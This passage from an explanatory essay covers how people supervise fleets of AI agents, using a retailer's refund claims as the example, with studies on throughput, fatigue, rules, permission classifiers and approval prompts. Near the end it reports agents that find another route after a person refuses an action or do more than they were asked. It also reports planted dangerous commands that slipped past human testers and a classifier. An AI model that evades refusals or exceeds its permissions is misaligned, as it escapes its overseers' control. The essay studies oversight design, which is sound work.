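| Tasks completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of keeping track (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and 14 of the 16 participants preferred ParallelPilot. Perceived control rose slightly, and participants' estimates of how often their interventions had successfully redirected an agent also changed, but neither change was statistically significant. Nine participants saw no difference in how easily they could verify the agents' output, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier with the ordinary assistant.

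The experiment was small, and some of the gain may not come from the software. Participants watched a five-minute video about the five practices before using the tool, and most of those who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it. But 14 people finished all six tasks with the tool, so the experiment could not show whether they could have done more.

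A bigger limitation for estimating span is that participants didn't have to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked that completed tasks matched real changes in the code, but they didn't measure how well participants could verify the work. In the refund example, this would be like leaving out the 6-minute reviews. At the measured rates, a task took about 3.7 minutes with the ordinary assistant and 2.2 with ParallelPilot. If each task also needed a 5-minute review that couldn't overlap with other work, the times would rise to 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the throughput gain would fall from 63% to about 20%.

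The participants' comments suggest why the dashboard didn't make them feel more in control. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched, which was tedious but kept them familiar with the work. With the dashboard they could skip this, and one participant reported "not thinking as hard." Spending less time regaining context raises fan-out, but developers may have needed some of that time to be able to judge an agent's work when it required their attention.

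### Fatigue

None of these formulas accounts for fatigue, which may make a supervisor's sixtieth review of the day slower or less careful than the first. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

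Rogelberg (2026) writes in *'AI brain fry' is real* that workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. "A lot of oversight" meant work like reading and interpreting text a model had written, as opposed to letting an agent handle administrative tasks. Reviewing escalated claims is closer to this high-oversight work. Respondents said they were more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with four or more, but a tool isn't an agent, so this doesn't show that people can manage only three agents.

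The survey uses self-reports and can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more tired for other reasons. Axios notes that AI can reduce fatigue when it takes over routine or repetitive work. But the refund supervisor's agents handle the routine claims, so the supervisor spends almost the whole day on difficult claims and audits.

If tiredness stretched the average review from 6 minutes to 7, the supervisor could oversee 34 agents instead of 40, and the retailer would notice because the queue would grow. If the tired supervisor still took 6 minutes per claim but missed more mistakes, the calculated span would stay at 40 and the retailer would be less likely to notice.

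## Deciding which choices need a person's judgment

With forty agents and half the day reserved for audits, the refund supervisor has time to decide about 30 of the day's 600 claims personally. The supervisor can't rely on the agents to choose those 30 by escalating difficult claims, because an agent that misunderstands a policy won't flag the claim as difficult. The supervisor should therefore sort the kinds of decision before writing any rules. The questions for each kind are whether anyone can state the right steps, whether the retailer can later tell a good decision from a bad one, how often the decision comes up, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the retailer can undo it.

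### Controlling steps, results or values

The first two questions come from management research. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes a parts distributor whose 22 purchasing employees bought about 100,000 different items a year. Its warehouses employed about 1,400 people, including about 150 managers. A purchasing manager could check a decision against competing bids, while a warehouse foreman had to watch people work and compare what they did with the rules.

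Ouchi argues that managers can measure only what workers do and the results. Which of these they should control depends on what they know.

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Right steps known** | Control either (Apollo moon program) | Control behavior (tin-can plant) |
| **Right steps unknown** | Control results (fashion boutique) | Rely on selection and shared values (research laboratory) |

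In a tin-can plant, someone who sees every step done properly knows the cans will be good. Nobody can write down how to be a good fashion buyer, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales, margins and markdowns. The Apollo program could have relied on either checking the steps or measuring the results. It used hundreds of ground controllers to check each step because even one failure would have been too damaging. A research laboratory can't rely on either method, since it may take decades to learn whether a discovery is valuable. It hires people whose long training has taught them what good science is, which Ouchi calls clan control.

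Refund claims fall into several of these cells. If an agent has checked the purchase date and the warehouse has scanned an unopened item, the refund is correct. Nobody can list everything to look for in a photo of a broken lamp, but the warehouse can inspect the lamp when it arrives. When a customer returns an item late because she was in hospital, the retailer has no complete list of good reasons for lateness, and no later event will show whether it decided correctly.

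Ouchi suggests that an organization can write a fairly small set of rules for 90% of events and leave the other 10% to a superior. For the retailer, 10% would be 60 claims a day, twice as many as the supervisor has time for.

### Whether trained values can replace supervision

Hospitals can leave diagnoses to doctors partly because medical training, as Ouchi points out, teaches values as well as skills. AI developers also try to train values into their models. If they succeed, the supervisor might leave decisions about late returns to the agents.

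*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, and compares this to trusting senior professionals instead of giving them checklists. It also warns that a model may learn unintended lessons from a narrow rule. For example, if Claude were trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. The document favors rules when mistakes are severe enough to make predictability critical, when the model's judgment may not be robust, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

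Ouchi thought clans couldn't cope with high turnover or with members who were too different from each other. Models avoid these two problems, because forty copies of one model differ little and the retailer can start another copy with the same training. Close supervision also alienates people, who then need even more monitoring, but logging every step an agent takes shouldn't have that effect.

But the retailer has much less reason to trust an agent's values than a hospital has to trust a doctor's. Ouchi (1980) argues in *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans* that clans are efficient when performance is hard to judge and members' goals largely agree. Askell and colleagues don't assume such agreement. They write that training is far from perfect and that a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, so people must remain able to correct it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists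 an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude that the company observed during evaluations and internal use.

The retailer can test a model by rerunning past claims, but it can grade the answers only if it knows which decisions were right. The test therefore works worst on claims like late returns, where the supervisor would most like to rely on the agents' values.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that managers can ask subordinates whether they see why something matters, and correct them if they don't. The paper adds that an agent has no professional socialization or unwritten knowledge of the organization, and that a conversation may not change how it behaves afterwards. That probably understates how much models learn about professional conduct from human text, but a model's developer can't teach it how generous a particular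 retailer wants to be. In the paper's example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence. Such an agent could write each reply well and still break the group's commitment to keep unpublished work confidential.

Ouchi also warns that a clan can go far wrong before anyone corrects it, and agents that share a fault are unlikely to correct each other. Values training is a good reason to let agents use judgment where mistakes have minor consequences and audits can find them, but the audits are still needed.

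### When a rule pays for itself

A speed limit is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is what lawyers call a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether someone decides what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because its author has to work out the answer in advance, but less work to apply. It is therefore worth writing when cases recur often. For rare cases, a standard takes less work overall, since nobody spends time settling questions that may never come up.

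If a rule takes an hour to write and saves 6 minutes a claim, the supervisor recovers the hour after 10 claims. Claims about opened boxes come up 30 times a day, so a rule about them recovers the hour on the first day. A rule for claims that come up only six times a day would do so within two days. If time were the only consideration, the supervisor should write a rule for almost everything.

But rules also cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should, which Kaplow calls over- and underinclusiveness. Suppose 10 of every 100 late returns deserve an exception, and refusing one of those loses the retailer a customer worth $60. A rule that refuses all 100 takes almost no time but costs $600 in lost customers. A supervisor paid $30 an hour needs 10 hours to judge all 100, which costs $300. If the supervisor judges them all correctly, judgment is cheaper however often late returns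 come up, because both costs grow in proportion to the number of returns.

The retailer could also improve its rule by adding an exception, such as accepting late returns with a letter from a hospital. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from whether to decide in advance, so either a rule or a standard can be simple or detailed.

AI agents change this comparison because applying a standard no longer takes much of anyone's time. An agent can apply "accept late returns if the customer had a good reason" about as quickly as it can apply a 30-day limit. But the rule still saves time in checking. The supervisor can compare two dates in seconds, but needs the full 6 minutes to decide whether the agent recognized a good reason.

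### Whether a person decides better than a rule

The calculation for late returns assumed that the supervisor judges every claim correctly, but research on prediction gives good reason to doubt this. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions from formulas with those of experts who weighed the same information informally. He considered only questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and thought experts were indispensable for open-ended ones.

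*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 factors, giving one point for each favorable one, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists in 1,000 cases.

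| | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist | Burgess's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when predicting success on parole | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| Correct when predicting a violation | 30% | 51% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also mark a prisoner "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for everyone.

Later reviews found much the same. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 predictions. According to Recht, mechanical methods were more accurate than experts by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 48 predictions and found that statistics did better in 52%, experts did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in 38%.

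Experts often reply that they notice decisive facts that a formula misses. In Meehl's example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that experts can spot such facts, but he thought someone should count how often their exceptions turn out to be right, and ignore the experts if they are right less often than the table. The refund supervisor can keep a similar count. There is little research on how well people use this discretion, and *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of risk assessment for convicted offenders, describes the power to override a score as "largely understudied."

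Recht argues that statistics wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Group together all cases with the same recorded facts, and let q be the share of a group in which some outcome occurs. Someone who uses only those facts has to make the same prediction, p, for the whole group. If S(p, 1) is the cost of that prediction when the outcome occurs and S(p, 0) the cost when it doesn't, the average cost is

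q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best prediction therefore depends only on q and the chosen costs, and the obvious way to estimate q is to count past cases.

For late returns, q is the share that deserve an exception, 0.1. Suppose an undeserved refund costs the retailer $20. Refusing every claim then costs an average of 0.1 × $60 = $6 per claim, and granting every claim costs 0.9 × $20 = $18, so the retailer should refuse them all. Granting becomes cheaper when q is above 0.25. If the record had a field for hospital letters, and most claims with a letter deserved a refund, the retailer should grant those claims by the same calculation. It can add a "broken leg" like this to the rule if it comes up often enough.

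A supervisor who reads the customers' messages can do better than the rule, but only if they judge the claims accurately enough. Suppose the supervisor grants 8 of the 10 deserving claims but also 12 of the 90 undeserving ones. They make 14 mistakes, while the rule makes 10. Losing the two customers they wrongly refused costs $120, the undeserved refunds cost $240 and the supervisor's time costs $300. The total is $660, compared with $600 under the rule. If the supervisor wrongly granted only six claims, the total would be $540. The retailer can't know whether the supervisor is accurate enough until somebody checks their decisions.

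This research mostly concerns formulas that researchers built from past cases. The retailer's 30-day limit probably isn't such a formula, so the findings may not apply to it. The general result may also not hold in a particular field. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found, from a limited number of studies, that the rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. When a rule missed fewer diagnoses, it usually also classified more healthy people as ill. Many earlier comparisons combined fields as different as finance, medicine and education, according to the same review.

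Average accuracy can also hide failure on rare events. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of 17 models that classified people accurately overall but predicted future suicides with "near zero" accuracy. Similarly, if three of the day's 600 claims come from a fraud ring, a rule that never flags fraud is right on 99.5% of claims but catches none of the three. Experts may do no better, since the same article reports that even the best-established risk factors for suicide predict little better than chance.

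Formulas also depend on how someone measured the outcome. If the retailer counts a decision as wrong only when a customer complains, it will count undeserved refunds as correct. Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and that formulas lose accuracy as the population changes.

None of these studies compared people with AI agents. An agent that decides whether a customer's excuse is good enough is weighing evidence informally, more like Meehl's experts than his formulas. The supervisor should therefore also count how often the agents' exceptions are right.

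### Sorting the refund claims

These considerations suggest an order for sorting each kind of claim:

1. If a mistake would be very costly and hard to undo, a person decides before anything happens.
2. Otherwise, if someone can state the right steps and the claim is common, the supervisor writes a rule.
3. Otherwise, if the retailer can later find out what was right, the agents decide and the supervisor audits them.
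4. Any other claims go to the supervisor while there is time for them. If there isn't, the agents decide and the supervisor's audits include some of these claims in full.

The table applies this to the retailer's 600 daily claims. A claim counts as "suspected fraud" if an agent would refuse it and close the customer's account.

| Kind of claim | Per day | Can the retailer undo a mistake? | Can it tell later what was right? | Cost of a mistake | Goes to |
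|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened, within 30 days | 420 | Usually | Yes, from dates and scans | Low | Rule |
| Damaged in transit | 120 | Seldom, once paid | Usually, by inspecting the item | Low | Agents, with audits |
| Opened box | 30 | Seldom, once paid | Yes, if the policy is clear | Low, but agents may all repeat it | Rule |
| Late, with a reason | 24 | Yes, if the customer complains | Rarely | Moderate | Person |
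| Suspected fraud | 6 | Seldom | Sometimes, much later | High | Person |

The last two rows total 30 claims, which at 6 minutes each use all 180 available minutes. The six suspected fraud claims go to a person because a false accusation does serious harm and checking the evidence takes only 36 minutes, though the supervisor may be no better than an agent at recognizing fraud.

Late returns are a much closer call, since the supervisor might do slightly worse than the rule. It still makes sense for the supervisor to decide them at first, because nobody yet knows how many deserve an exception. After 20 working days, the supervisor will have made 480 decisions with recorded reasons. If hospital stays often appear among those reasons, the retailer can write a rule for them. The retailer can also have the agents decide the same claims with payments switched off, and have a second person decide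 some without seeing the first answers. If the agents agree with the supervisor about as often as the second person does, they could take over these claims, with audits. The agents would need to take over sooner if each late return takes 12 minutes, because the 24 that arrive each day would then take 288 minutes.

### Reviewing plans before work starts

The table works for decisions that recur, but agents also do large one-off jobs. Suppose the retailer recalls a kettle and asks an agent to refund all 2,000 buyers. Reviewing every refund would take 200 hours. The supervisor could instead spend 20 minutes reading the agent's plan, which sets out who counts as a buyer, how much each person gets, and what happens to people who already returned the kettle. A mistake in the plan could affect all 2,000 refunds, and it is easy to correct before the agent has paid anyone.

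Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated systems, divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Because monitoring suffers most as agents do more on their own, Baum and colleagues propose that the person set rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions before the agent starts, then inspect what happened and revise them. The programmers in Microsoft's ParallelPilot study similarly wrote down constraints and success criteria before starting their agents.

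A plan leaves out much of what the agent will do. It may include a step to exclude customers who have already had a refund, but omit that the agent will look for them in only one of the retailer's two payment systems. The supervisor can ask about this if they think of it and are willing to send the plan back. They can also add conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. If the kettles cost $40 each, the refunds should come to at most $80,000, so the agent could stop before exceeding that amount, or as soon as it finds a buyer who has already had a refund.

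## Writing the rules agents work under

Rules now cover 450 of the retailer's 600 daily claims, and of these, the 30 about opened boxes are the hardest to get right. The retailer can't sell an opened item as new, so it doesn't want to refund customers who open something and then change their minds. Suppose the supervisor writes, "Refuse refunds on opened items unless they are faulty." The supervisor still has to decide where to put this sentence, because its placement affects how reliably forty agents follow it.

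### Rules that agents read and rules that software enforces

Formalization takes several forms with agents, most of which come from software development.

| Form | Example at the retailer | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Task specification | "Refund everyone who bought the recalled kettle" | The agent |
| Standing instruction file | The opened-box rule, which agents read before every claim | The agent |
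| Permission list | Agents can pay refunds but can't change a customer's address | Software |
| Automated tests | New instructions go live only if agents settle 50 old claims correctly | Software |
| Style checks | The system rejects a record with an unknown reason code | Software |
| Required logs | Each record names a rule and the evidence for applying it | The agent, though software can check for blanks |

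An agent has to interpret an instruction file, so it may overlook or misunderstand a sentence. A payment system that rejects every refund above $200 enforces that limit whether or not the agent understood it. But software can enforce only what it can measure, so it can check the amount of a refund but not whether a lamp is faulty. It can also reject a record that lists no evidence, but it will accept one that lists "photo" even if the agent never opened the photo.

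The retailer could have a second model look at the lamp. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks separates checks run by ordinary programs from checks made by models. Programs are fast, cheap and reliable. Models are slower, cost more and may give different answers on different runs, but they can judge meaning. Böckeler also separates guides, which steer an agent before it acts, from sensors, which check its work afterwards. Agents with only sensors keep repeating the same mistakes, but without sensors nobody finds out whether the rules worked.

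Long and colleagues cite research in which developers often skimmed or ignored long logs of what an agent had done. This is another reason to give each claim's record a few fixed fields.

### How one OpenAI team wrote rules for coding agents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a software product with Codex, the company's coding agent, writing all of the code, tests and documentation. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and five months later had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. It grew from three engineers to seven, who averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, and the team estimates that building it took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

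Lopopolo says in *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than doing it by hand. The agents lacked tools and structure. When one failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it, rather than telling the agent to try harder.

The engineers first put all their guidance into one large instruction file, which failed. The file took up space that the model needed for the task and the code, and it marked so many things as important that agents couldn't tell which ones mattered. Rules in it went out of date, people stopped maintaining it, and it was hard to check automatically. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents, pointing to a folder of design documents, plans and product specifications. Agents open the documents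 they need.

Agents can't see agreements people make in a chat thread or knowledge they haven't written down, so the engineers kept moving this information into the repository. Programs check that the documents link to each other and are up to date. An agent also regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

Documentation alone didn't keep the code consistent, so the engineers divided each part of the product into layers and allowed code in one layer to depend on another only in a set direction. Linters, programs that scan code for violations, enforce this rule as well as naming conventions, log formats and limits on file size. The engineers wrote the error messages to explain how to fix the problem, so an agent that breaks a rule learns at once how to comply. Within these limits the agents have a lot of freedom. For example, they must check the structure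 of data when it enters the system, but can choose how.

Many of the rules began as corrections. If an alert shows that the software can wait forever for a reply from another computer, Lopopolo asks Codex to set a time limit and to require such limits in the reliability documents. When a written rule isn't enough, "we promote the rule into code."

The agents also copied bad patterns already in the code. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning these up. It then wrote down a set of "golden principles" and had agents look for violations in the background. These agents propose small corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

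People still decide what to build, turn users' feedback into success criteria, and check the results. They don't have to read a change before it becomes part of the product, and most human review now happens afterwards. But a person decides when to prepare a release, and someone has to test and approve the app before it goes to users. Lopopolo told Latent Space that problems that are both hard and new still need people.

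Lopopolo defends merging changes with few checks because mistakes are easy to correct and waiting wastes time. That is reasonable for software that someone will test before release, but less so for refunds, because the money leaves the company as soon as the agent makes a mistake.

The engineers' work remained demanding as automation increased. With a newer model in January, they reached five to ten pull requests each per day, and constantly switching between agents exhausted Lopopolo. The team then built a system called Symphony to run the agents without someone at a terminal. If a person rejects a change, Symphony deletes the work and starts again, but the engineer is first supposed to work out what the agent did wrong and fix the cause.

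Soon after OpenAI's account appeared, Böckeler (2026) commented on it in *Harness Engineering*. Böckeler hadn't examined the code, and noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing AI can maintain software. Böckeler's main criticism was that the measures all concern the code's internal quality, and that the account leaves out checks on whether the software does what it should. This is a little harsh, since Lopopolo describes agents that reproduce a bug in the running app, fix it, and record videos of the failure and the repair. But the account doesn't give figures for how many bugs got through. In the refund example, this would be like a system that guarantees tidy records without showing how many customers got the right decision.

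The retailer would also find it harder to start. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on this repository's structure and tools, and shouldn't be expected elsewhere without similar investment. A company with ten years of policies, exceptions and habits is more like an old codebase, and *Harness engineering for coding agent users* says old codebases are where controls are most needed and hardest to build.

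### Rules that help and rules that only restrain

Human organizations also have rules that people ignore. In the late 1940s, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner led a study of a gypsum mine and factory where a strict new manager had replaced a lenient one. Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* summarizes the three patterns Gouldner found. In mock bureaucracy, neither managers nor workers followed the rules, usually because someone higher up had imposed them. In representative bureaucracy, both sides thought the rules made sense. In punishment-centered bureaucracy, one side forced its rules on the other.

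Mock rules are a particular hazard with agents. Suppose the retailer's manual still requires a receipt, although its clerks stopped asking for one years ago because they can look up the order. A new clerk soon learns this from colleagues, but forty agents that read the manual may refuse every customer without a receipt. Before giving agents an old manual, the retailer should compare it with what the clerks did.

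Gouldner's patterns depend largely on whether the two sides' interests conflict. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) replied that the design of a rule can itself help create conflict. They distinguished enabling rules, which help people do their work and deal with surprises, from coercive rules, which force reluctant people to comply.

At one company, engineers wrote procedures to meet the ISO 9000 quality standard and had workers sign them like contracts. The procedures didn't give reasons, and workers secretly found ways around them. At the NUMMI car plant in California, which used Toyota's methods, workers timed their own jobs and wrote detailed procedures with their supervisors. If someone departed from a procedure, either that person needed training or the procedure needed revision.

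Adler and Borys wanted to explain employees' attitudes, which matter less with agents. But enabling rules also help whoever follows them handle cases the rules' author didn't foresee. That suggests three tests for any rule agents read: whether the agent can see the reason for it, whether the agent can report that it doesn't fit, and whether a report can get it changed.

The opened-box rule fails all three. It gives no reason, so an agent has little basis for judging whether the supervisor meant to refuse an odd case. The agent can only pay or refuse, so it has no way to report a problem, and the supervisor won't learn that the rule needs changing.

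OpenAI's team ran into trouble with the second test. It had agents review each other's code and told the agent that wrote a change to respond to every comment. At first the writing agent went along with every suggestion, and some changes never got finished. The engineers then told reviewers to favor accepting changes and leave out minor complaints, and let the writing agent postpone or dispute suggestions. One of the podcast's hosts worried that an engineer who turns a single incident into a permanent rule won't have thought of the exceptions. Lopopolo again answered that the agents can push back.

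Getting a rule changed is harder, because somebody has to act on the reports. Adler and Borys describe a company whose engineers secretly skipped steps in the procedure for changing product designs. A task force found that the engineers could safely skip some steps, so it replaced the single procedure with four and added guidelines for choosing between them. The retailer could use reports from agents in the same way. At OpenAI, Codex writes the changes to its own rules. But refund agents read messages from people who want money, so they should be able to propose a new rule, but only the supervisor should be able to adopt it.

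The drawback of explaining a rule to an agent is that a customer may persuade it that the reason doesn't apply to her, even when it does. Adler and Borys thought enabling rules were impossible where goals diverge, and the retailer's goals do diverge from those of a dishonest claimant. Limits that protect against fraud, or against an agent that has gone wrong, should therefore be in software that no argument can change. For example, the agent can know the reason for the $200 limit and can report that it doesn't fit, but it can't pay more than $200.

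### How rules fail

Rules can leave gaps that automatic checks may miss. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* notes that no such check can establish correctness if people haven't clearly specified what they want. Rules can also conflict. An agent instructed to settle each claim in a single reply, and also to ask for a photo when the fault is unclear, has to break one of those rules when it gets an unclear claim.

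*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes insurance clerks in much the same position. Their company measured how accurately they handled surgical claims by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained loudly about underpayments but often kept quiet about overpayments. The doctor's statement often didn't make clear which of two operations the patient had had. Asking would have taken time, and the company also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days. New clerks in several sections soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

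Kerr partly blames managers' fascination with simple, "objective" measures, which may work for highly predictable tasks but tend to displace the real goal in other tasks. A bad measure can affect refund agents even though they don't get raises, because the supervisor may use it to choose their instructions. Suppose 12 of the 120 daily claims for damaged goods don't deserve a refund. Cautious instructions lead the agents to refuse those 12 claims and 3 deserving ones, while generous instructions lead them to pay all 120. At the costs assumed for late returns ($60 for a wrongly refused customer, $20 for an undeserved refund), the cautious instructions cost $180 a day and the generous ones $240. A supervisor who compares the number of complaints will still choose the generous instructions, because they produce none.

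The same thing can happen with code when it is judged by whether the agent's own tests pass. Böckeler thinks developers who give agents a lot of autonomy trust AI-written tests too much.

Permissions fail in a different way, by growing. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked before running a command, and users could write standing rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any code in a programming language such as Python. These permissions are nearly equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the two figures are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they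 cover all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approval prompts with a permission classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Still, the pattern is easy to understand, because each broad rule saves the user some interruptions and the user has little reason to narrow it later.

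One broad permission can make many narrower rules useless. Suppose the retailer lets its agents give unhappy customers unlimited store credit. An agent that can't refund an opened kettle can then give the customer $40 of credit instead, so the opened-box rule saves the retailer very little.

Anthropic deals with this by suspending the broadest rules while the classifier is on, because those rules would let commands skip it. It has also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. The retailer could similarly have the payment system count credit toward the $200 limit, and have permissions expire after a month unless the supervisor renews them.

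### Breaking and repairing the opened-box rule

A customer orders a red kettle and receives a working blue one. She could discover the mistake only by opening the box. All forty agents would deny her a refund under the rule "Refuse refunds on opened items unless they are faulty". If three such claims arrive each day and each refusal loses the retailer a customer worth $60, the rule costs the retailer $180 a day.

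The supervisor could add "or the wrong item", but that would leave the next gap just as hard to notice. A better repair also includes the reason and a way to report problems:

> We can't sell opened items as new, so we don't refund customers who open an item and change their mind. Pay the refund if the item is faulty or isn't the item on the order. Record which of these applies and your evidence. If neither applies but refusing wouldn't serve the purpose of this rule, don't decide the claim. Mark it "rule doesn't fit" and explain why.

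Before using this version, the supervisor reruns the 150 opened-box claims from the last five days with payments switched off. Suppose 19 decisions change from refusal to payment. The supervisor spends 114 minutes reading those 19 and finds that in 15 the customer did receive the wrong item. In the other four, the customer received the right item but wrote "this isn't what I ordered" because the color had looked different on the website, and the agents accepted that statement as evidence.

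The supervisor could add a sentence about colors, but software can check for wrong items more reliably. The agent now has to get a photo of the barcode, and the payment system releases a wrong-item refund only if the barcode differs from the one on the order. When the supervisor reruns the claims, the four payments become refusals again and the other 15 still go through.

This rule has a gap too. If the manufacturer put a blue kettle in a box for a red one, the barcode matches the order and the payment system blocks the refund. But this time the agent can mark the claim "rule doesn't fit" and the supervisor can decide it. After a few such claims, the supervisor might allow as evidence a photo of the kettle itself, checked by a second model.

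Agents may use the new option too often or too rarely. If they marked all 30 opened-box claims a day, reading them would take 180 minutes, which is all the time the supervisor has for escalations. If they never marked any, the rule might fit every claim, or the agents might be ignoring the option. The supervisor can check by temporarily deleting "or isn't the item on the order" from the rule and rerunning the 15 wrong-item claims. If the agents refuse all 15 without marking one, the lack of reports doesn't show that the rule works.

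## Approving actions one at a time

A supervisor who doubts that the opened-box rule works could make the agents ask for approval before they pay anyone. With an approval prompt, the agent stops before a single action and shows it to a person, who allows or refuses it. The agent then carries on or tries something else. Coding agents such as Claude Code have traditionally worked this way.

Requiring a person to approve every action gives them less control than it seems to, because they can judge only what the prompt shows, which is usually a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. One prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned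 on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

An approval prompt also covers only one action. A $40 refund may look fine each time an agent asks, even if it is the customer's ninth this month. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another way to proceed when a person refuses an action. Software practitioners in that study also described agents that did more than they were asked to while staying within their permissions.

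Approving every action also leaves the supervisor little time for each one. If each refund claim takes five actions, such as looking up the order and opening a photo, forty agents produce 3,000 prompts a day. The supervisor's 360 minutes allow about 7 seconds for each. If the agents ask only before payments, the supervisor is back to 36 seconds per claim, which was already too little.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

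In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how closely people read these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

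Anthropic reports that the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while its permission classifier blocked 89% of them.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software developer Simon Willison noted that the classifier still let 11% through. The testers would have caught few of those, since they approved 110 of the 116. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

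Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results a week before making the classifier the default for several subscription plans. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect. A developer whose database is at risk may well read more carefully, but even if that tripled the share of dangerous commands caught, the share would be only 41%.

I would be more cautious about the planted command, because a clearly dangerous command is probably the easiest kind for a classifier to recognize. Many real mistakes are ordinary commands applied to the wrong thing, such as deleting a colleague's files, and someone who knows the project may notice those when a classifier doesn't. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because a checker that refused everything would also have caught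 100% of the planted commands.

People do much better in easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or deny every action an AI assistant proposed during a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked about 60% of these and still allowed 94% of the actions the task required. But they had three advantages that a developer approving commands all afternoon lacks: the prompts were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal.

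### Prompts, plans and real sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because most prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. OpenAI reports that Auto-review, Codex's automated reviewer, approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

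Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, however, which suggests that they read them. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the usual prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

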